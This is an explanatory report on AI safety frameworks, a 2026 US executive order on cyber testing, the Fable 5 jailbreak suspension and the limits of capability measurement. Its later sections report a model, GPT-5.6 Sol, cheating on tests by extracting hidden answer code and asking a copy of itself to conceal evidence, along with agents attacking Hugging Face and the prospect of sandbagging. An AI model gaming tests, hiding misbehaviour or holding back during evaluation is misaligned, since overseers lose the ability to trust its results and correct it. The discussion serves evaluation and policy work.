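Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety measures when there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have adequate ones.

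Both conditions are hard to meet. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so there would rarely be clear evidence that no rival is close. The other commitment would not apply if even one competitor were careless. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but a company with no policy could make the same statement.

Critics think this abandons the policy's purpose. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that Anthropic gave up unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions that included delaying Claude Mythos and filtering biological questions aggressively. His examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, but they don't show that it would do so when bound by a rule it had not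 just chosen.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November raises the same question. Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January to better secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The article accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

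In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt on their own into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first described, didn't need them. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security, it narrowed that security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak available to many users than from a stolen model.

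These reasons may well be right, and a company that never corrected its first guesses would have a worse policy. But when a company changes a rule just as the old one is about to apply to a model, outsiders have difficulty telling whether it is fixing a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient requirement. Anthropic does publish each version with a log of changes, and its board must approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board.

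### OpenAI's changes before and after Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI also made the consequences of crossing its thresholds more conditional. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now release a High model with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

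This partly undoes the benefit of the 2021 baseline. A rival's release does not change whether a model is High or Critical, but it can change what OpenAI has to do. Anthropic's policy has the same structure, because Anthropic may justify going ahead in a risk report by arguing that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. It must then explain the comparison, and its board and the Trust must approve the report if the argument is a major part of the justification.

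OpenAI had also not finished defining how it would respond to a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed this out soon after the April 2025 revision, and criticized the framework for giving little detail on how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI needed a defined response by August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before.

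Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the two events as its reasons for strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The April 2025 version of the framework dealt mostly with what happens before a release, while the Hugging Face attack came from models being tested.

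OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the framework by early December, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new practices. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. Training takes place without live internet access. The company also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

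These changes made OpenAI's rules stricter, whereas those of April 2025 had mostly given the company more leeway. OpenAI made both sets of changes and could reverse either on its own.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond each threshold, and that the first should concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI pointed to the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge, but OpenAI used it to argue for a shared rule.

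OpenAI suggested measuring models by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

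Perplexity is closely related to the loss in scaling laws. Like training compute, it could miss a model that had extra training on software attacks. A shared threshold based mainly on perplexity would be easier to state than "meaningful help to a novice", but it would no longer describe a particular danger.

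## What happened when the US government acted on tested cyber capability in 2026?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for the government to test AI models in addition to the developers' own tests, but only for cyber ability. Ten days later, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to a commercial AI model because of a concern about its cyber ability. The department used export control law because the order's tests did not exist yet.

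### How the order works

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process for the most capable models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process (a set of secret tests) for "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian systems.
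2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is building meets the designation.
3. If the model does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

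The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum or maximum for the time between those two releases.

Step 1 is also unclear. The order has officials determine "the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. On a narrow reading, the director sets the threshold, but someone else could apply it to each model. Commentators generally assume the director does both.

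Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A developer could therefore ignore the process, or take part, learn that its model can break into almost any system, and release it anyway. But the clause covers only "this section", so officials can still use any powers that other laws give them.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design would have gaps if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding many sensitive details about models would become a target for attackers.

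### One danger instead of three

The order differs from its 2023 predecessor, Executive Order 14110, in nearly every respect that matters for designation.

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks, escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
| Trigger for the government's involvement | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | The result of a classified test |
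| Can a developer predict the result from public information? | Yes, by estimating its compute | No |
| Consequence | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |

The 2026 order has no conditions about parameters, training data or general usefulness. The NSA's tests should catch even a small model that is excellent at finding software flaws, if its developer submits it.

The 2026 order's category, however, does not cover biology. A model that gave novices serious help with anthrax but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. OpenAI could rate such a model High under its own framework, but the government would have no corresponding label for it.

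Developers also can't run a classified test themselves, whereas they can calculate an operation count. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the result. She would use either trigger only as a screen, followed by fuller evaluations and checks for material changes after training.

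### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many probably innocent requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal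 jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get past some of the safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

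The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide that evening, including for Americans.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

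### Two accounts of the danger

The government has not published its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public version of its case, which comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. An anonymous White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours begging the company to work with them.

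Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said the flaws in the demonstration were minor, previously known and simple enough for other public models to find without a jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

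The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only a borderline behaviour, which the company blocked out of caution, and none of the model's unusual abilities. It added that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially stop, because all developers' safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of flaws, while its later post acknowledged the exploit code. But it named the models it tested, so others can check the claim, and outside opinion has mostly agreed with it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Independent researchers who analysed Amazon's report found that it fell short of a full jailbreak producing working attack code, according to Justin Hendrix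 in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* found the reported abilities well below the state of the art.

The comparison with weaker models can't settle everything, because weak and strong models will both find easy flaws. Equal results on those are little evidence of what the strong model would do with hard ones. Officials may have feared that the same method, or a slightly better one, would let users find hard flaws too. That would have been a reasonable worry about a model that Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. If that was their reason, they did not tell Anthropic, which says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

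### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so more than 99% of the time. It also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models within the Commerce Department's NIST, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards that another part had treated as a reason for a shutdown.

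The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In its description of the safeguards, Anthropic says that Fable 5 aims to refuse penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a network with its owner's permission. The company admits that only context separates this work from a crime, and it plans to keep blocking these requests until it can better limit access to people it trusts. The block is meant to keep the model from helping criminals, but it also denies some help to the hospital's security team.

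According to the Atlantic Council's account of a letter by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and confine Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The company and the department negotiated these terms in private, so the next developer in the same position can't look up what would satisfy the government.

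### Capability as the trigger, nationality as the consequence

Officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do once someone got past its safeguards, but the letter restricted access by nationality. Taken literally, it would have barred a Canadian hospital's security team from using the model, but not an American ransomware gang.

The reason is that Commerce used export controls, which restrict transfers to foreign countries and, under a rule on "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. They do not cover American users. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access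 to an AI model.

It is also doubtful that the law reaches that far. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software that runs on American servers, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such remote access. Commerce might argue instead that a model's answers are controlled technology when they help with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds that arguable, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

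The letter followed new information about Fable 5's safeguards, not a change in its ability. The model had the same weights on 12 June as on 9 June, when it went on sale after government testing. Under a definition like the 2023 order's, which disregards safeguards, it would have been in the dangerous category from the start, and a jailbreak would not have changed its status. In June, officials acted on a jailbreak without a rule for how serious one had to be.

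BIS's AI Diffusion Rule at least published a threshold, 10^26 operations, so companies could tell which weights it covered. The letter to Anthropic gave no such threshold. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Without a standard, it is hard to tell whether the government restricted Anthropic's model because it was more dangerous or because the company's relations with the government were worse. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls.

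The shutdown also hurt customers who had no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its teams' loss of access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply with such an order. With that information, the company might be able to apply a future ban on foreigners without cutting off other users.

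Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but it wants a process set out in statute that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Under a process the Atlantic Council proposes, the government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the severity that separates a fixable bug from an emergency, the notice a company gets, and a way to appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. Such rules might not have prevented the June order, but Anthropic could have contested a written finding instead of negotiating for 19 days.

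### A scale for jailbreaks

Software engineers have a common scoring system for the severity of vulnerabilities, but there was none for jailbreaks. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score goes to one that produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
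- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took a specialist months and remains confidential gets zero.

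The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique exposed a serious new flaw in software that millions of people use.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account of the June episode, weaker models matched every result of Amazon's technique, so it would presumably score zero too.

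This is a moving baseline, unlike the fixed 2021 baseline in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It makes sense for a decision about one jailbreak, because blocking Fable 5 would do little to protect a hospital if criminals could find the same flaw with a free tool. But the scale could understate a problem common to the whole industry. If people could jailbreak two rival models into the same attack, each company could point to the other and report a small gain. The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, but it isn't clear whether that includes what those resources can do when jailbroken.

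The scale has no official force and doesn't set a level at which a government should step in. Anthropic commits to begin mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid. The scale would let the company and the government argue about the same four things, which they had no agreed way to do in June.

### The framework that stayed private

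The White House finished the order's voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The order allows the tests to be secret, and the threshold is classified, but the framework itself is not. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

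Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks about a meeting with selected companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged them to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This gives testers something close to the real product but leaves less time to fix any problem they find. Axios reported in September that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies have been working largely from memory. The final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks before.

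OpenAI has used the process at least once. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the experience "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI placed Astra at its own Critical level for cyberattacks, but the public therefore doesn't know whether the NSA designated it a covered frontier model, or whether the NSA's test agreed with OpenAI's.

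A coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups object to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August briefings, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. The government knows least about the models of firms it didn't brief. Some of these firms may stay out of the process because they don't know what it involves, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

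It is also in doubt whether participation is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The government had reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June and give it first to approved organisations, which OpenAI did for two weeks. HSF Kramer notes that companies deciding whether to take part have to consider that the government may otherwise impose export controls. Taking part doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid them, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release.

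### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. No outsider has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. If a badly built test gave a dangerous model a low score, the developer might welcome the result and the public would never hear of the error. A developer that thought its model had scored too high would have to dispute a result whose basis it might not be allowed to see.

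The federation proposes that independent assessors examine the tests. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centres are less clearly independent of the NSA than of AI companies, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

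The Atlantic Council would go further by putting CAISI in charge of evaluation and letting BIS restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. A standards body that works under public agreements is easier to hold to account than an intelligence agency. However, CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, and De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told it to stop publishing its assessments. The Atlantic Council also warns that linking evaluation to enforcement may lead companies to share less, because what they disclose could get their products suspended.

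The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Officials and AI companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but those deadlines belong to a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord.

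### The case for secrecy

A good test of hacking ability is itself sensitive. It may contain working attacks or unpatched flaws, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from its pass mark what the NSA regards as a serious threat. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. Developers also have secrets to protect, and would be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if details might become public.

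Two of the critics, De Mooy and the Atlantic Council, accept that some technical details may need to stay classified. De Mooy cites the export rules for encryption as a model. For decades, those rules set public limits on key length in bits, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. An exporter could tell from the length of a key whether it needed a licence. She suggests that the government could likewise publish the kinds of automated attack that trigger a review.

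Unlike key length, which is an exact number, "automated cyber-capabilities" is a description, so a public AI threshold would probably be about as vague as the ones companies write for themselves. It would still give developers a rough idea of whether their models met it.

Keeping the framework secret is much harder to justify than keeping the tests secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review can last, how a company can appeal, or how a bank qualifies as a trusted partner.

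Officials can also publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not name the systems, but they and the companies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A bank could at least start planning on that basis, although it would have to trust the agencies.

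## Can dangerous capabilities be measured accurately enough to draw a line?

Outsiders can't judge the NSA's test because it is secret. Other testers publish their methods and results, which show where measurements of dangerous capability can go wrong.

Suppose a regulator wants a legal category for models that could take over a hospital's computer network. It can't test this on a real hospital, so it builds a mock network and sets goals for the attack (the task set). Its staff give the model instructions, tools and a computing budget (the elicitation), run it several times and turn the results into a number (the score). From the score, they infer how much harm the model could do to real hospitals, which have security staff and alarms, and compare that conclusion with the threshold in the rule. A mistake at any step can put the model in the wrong category.

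Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is much harder than showing that it has one. A single well-documented success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure may have other causes than a lack of ability. The testers may have run the model too few times, given it poor tools, chosen the wrong tasks, or not noticed that it was holding back.

### Three runs out of ten

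The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a mock company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. The institute then received a newer checkpoint, which is a later version of the same model. That version finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

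A rise from 3 successes in 10 runs to 6 in 10 looks like a doubling, but ten runs are too few to establish one. A model's true success rate is the share of runs it would finish if testers could repeat the test forever, and an exact 95% interval puts limits on that rate. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7%, the rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

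Confidence intervals can overlap even when two rates differ, so comparing the two versions directly is better. One succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. If they were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Testers would need more than 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

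AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger. It was the first model to finish a second mock network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Counting the steps a model completes also gives testers more information from each run. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Whether ten runs are enough depends on how the rule defines the category. If it covers any model that can finish the attack at all, three successes show that the model qualifies. If it covers only models that finish more than half the time, neither three nor six successes in ten runs can show whether the model qualifies.

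Ruling out takes many more runs. Suppose a weaker model fails all ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could easily look harmless. (This is the limit for a tester who worries only about underestimating the model. The two-sided method used above gives 31%.)

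To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, testers need 299 runs without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is less than 5%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so 299 runs could use about 30 billion tokens for one model, one task and one set of tools.

A 1% success rate matters because attackers can keep trying. If a criminal group used a model with that success rate against 300 hospitals whose networks resembled the mock network, it would expect to take over about three of them. But the same model would fail all ten runs of a typical test about 90% of the time.

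These calculations cover only chance variation between runs with the same set-up. They don't allow for the possibility that the set-up itself is poor.

### Two scores for one model

The puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest recent example of how much elicitation matters. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it measured the model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

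OpenAI had already reported in July that the same features made a difference for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this was 34 points above Astra's best result with the standard harness. The technology news site also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

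If a law put every model that scored above 80% on such a test into a category, Astra's inclusion would depend on the harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its score is better for comparisons. The other score measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A rule about danger should give that score more weight, since criminals will use whatever tools work best.

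Regulators therefore face a trade-off in choosing a set-up. If the rule fixed the tools, instructions and computing budget, two AI testers could get about the same result, as two laboratories do when they measure lead in a toy. But a fixed set-up soon goes out of date, and it understates the capabilities of any model that needs a different one. AISI accepts this compromise in one series of tests, where it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. It says this limit understates what the models can do. In its mock networks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

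Safeguards complicate elicitation too. The US and EU definitions disregard them, so how often a model refuses to help doesn't determine whether it meets those definitions. Testers of closed models need the developer to turn the safeguards off. For example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and disabled the biological filters on GPT-5.5 for tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. A regulator without the developer's cooperation would have to rely on jailbreaks, and a failed jailbreak doesn't show what the model could do without safeguards.

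### Counting a cheat

Testers can also disagree about what counts as success. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

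The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the second interval is so wide.

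The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software doesn't get it from a model that stole the answer, so cheating counts as a failure. If a regulator wants to know whether the model can break into systems, obtaining files the testers had hidden is evidence that it can. The regulator would have to choose the scoring rule before testing, or the parties would argue for whichever rule gave the result they preferred.

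METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, mainly because other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

### Models that notice the test

A model may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, deliberately doing badly at a dangerous task so that testers underestimate it.

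METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but it doesn't report how often this happened. It did measure the cheating, and the gap between 11 and over 270 hours shows how much a model's response to the test can change the result. METR adds that the rate of cheating can depend on the instructions and the exact wording of a task, so a model might cheat less on a differently worded test.

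In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

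More runs don't correct for a model that holds back during testing. The calculation that 299 failures put a model's success rate below 1% assumes that it tries as hard in the test as it would for a criminal. If the model recognises the test and holds back in all 299 runs, the estimate will be precise but too low.

### Tests the newest models have outgrown

A test also has to be hard enough. AISI has a set of cyber tasks that are narrower than its mock networks. The longest takes a person an estimated 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon.

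Models have reached the ceiling of other tests too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge, though the results were less conclusive on multi-step tasks.

If a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test can still show that the model has the capability, but it can't show how much further the model's ability goes. This matters when a framework has two levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, because two models could both score 100% when only one of them is Critical.

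Biology tests have lost more of their value for ruling out danger than for confirming it. According to a post by an organiser of a laboratory trial for METR (2026), AI companies could until recently cite tests on which their models did worse than experts as evidence that the risk was low. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so companies have lost their easiest way to rule out the danger.

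Harder tests take time to build, partly because someone has to establish how hard they are. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing one expert on a 200-hour task would take five working weeks, and a reliable baseline needs more than one expert.

### What a test score means for a hospital

Even a perfect score on a mock network doesn't show how a model would perform on a real one. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, lacks defensive tools that companies often use, and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The test also starts with the attacker inside the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

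This is enough to worry a small hospital with old software and no security staff, but it is much less informative about the risk to a large bank. A legal category for models that endanger "critical infrastructure" would cover both.

In biology the gap between test and reality is wider. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biological problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

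Solving problems about viruses on a computer is very different from making a virus in a laboratory, but a regulator who had only this study might well conclude that the models gave novices "meaningful" help.

### The laboratory trial

The largest hands-on study so far is the randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The few earlier studies were mostly small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot among employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience.

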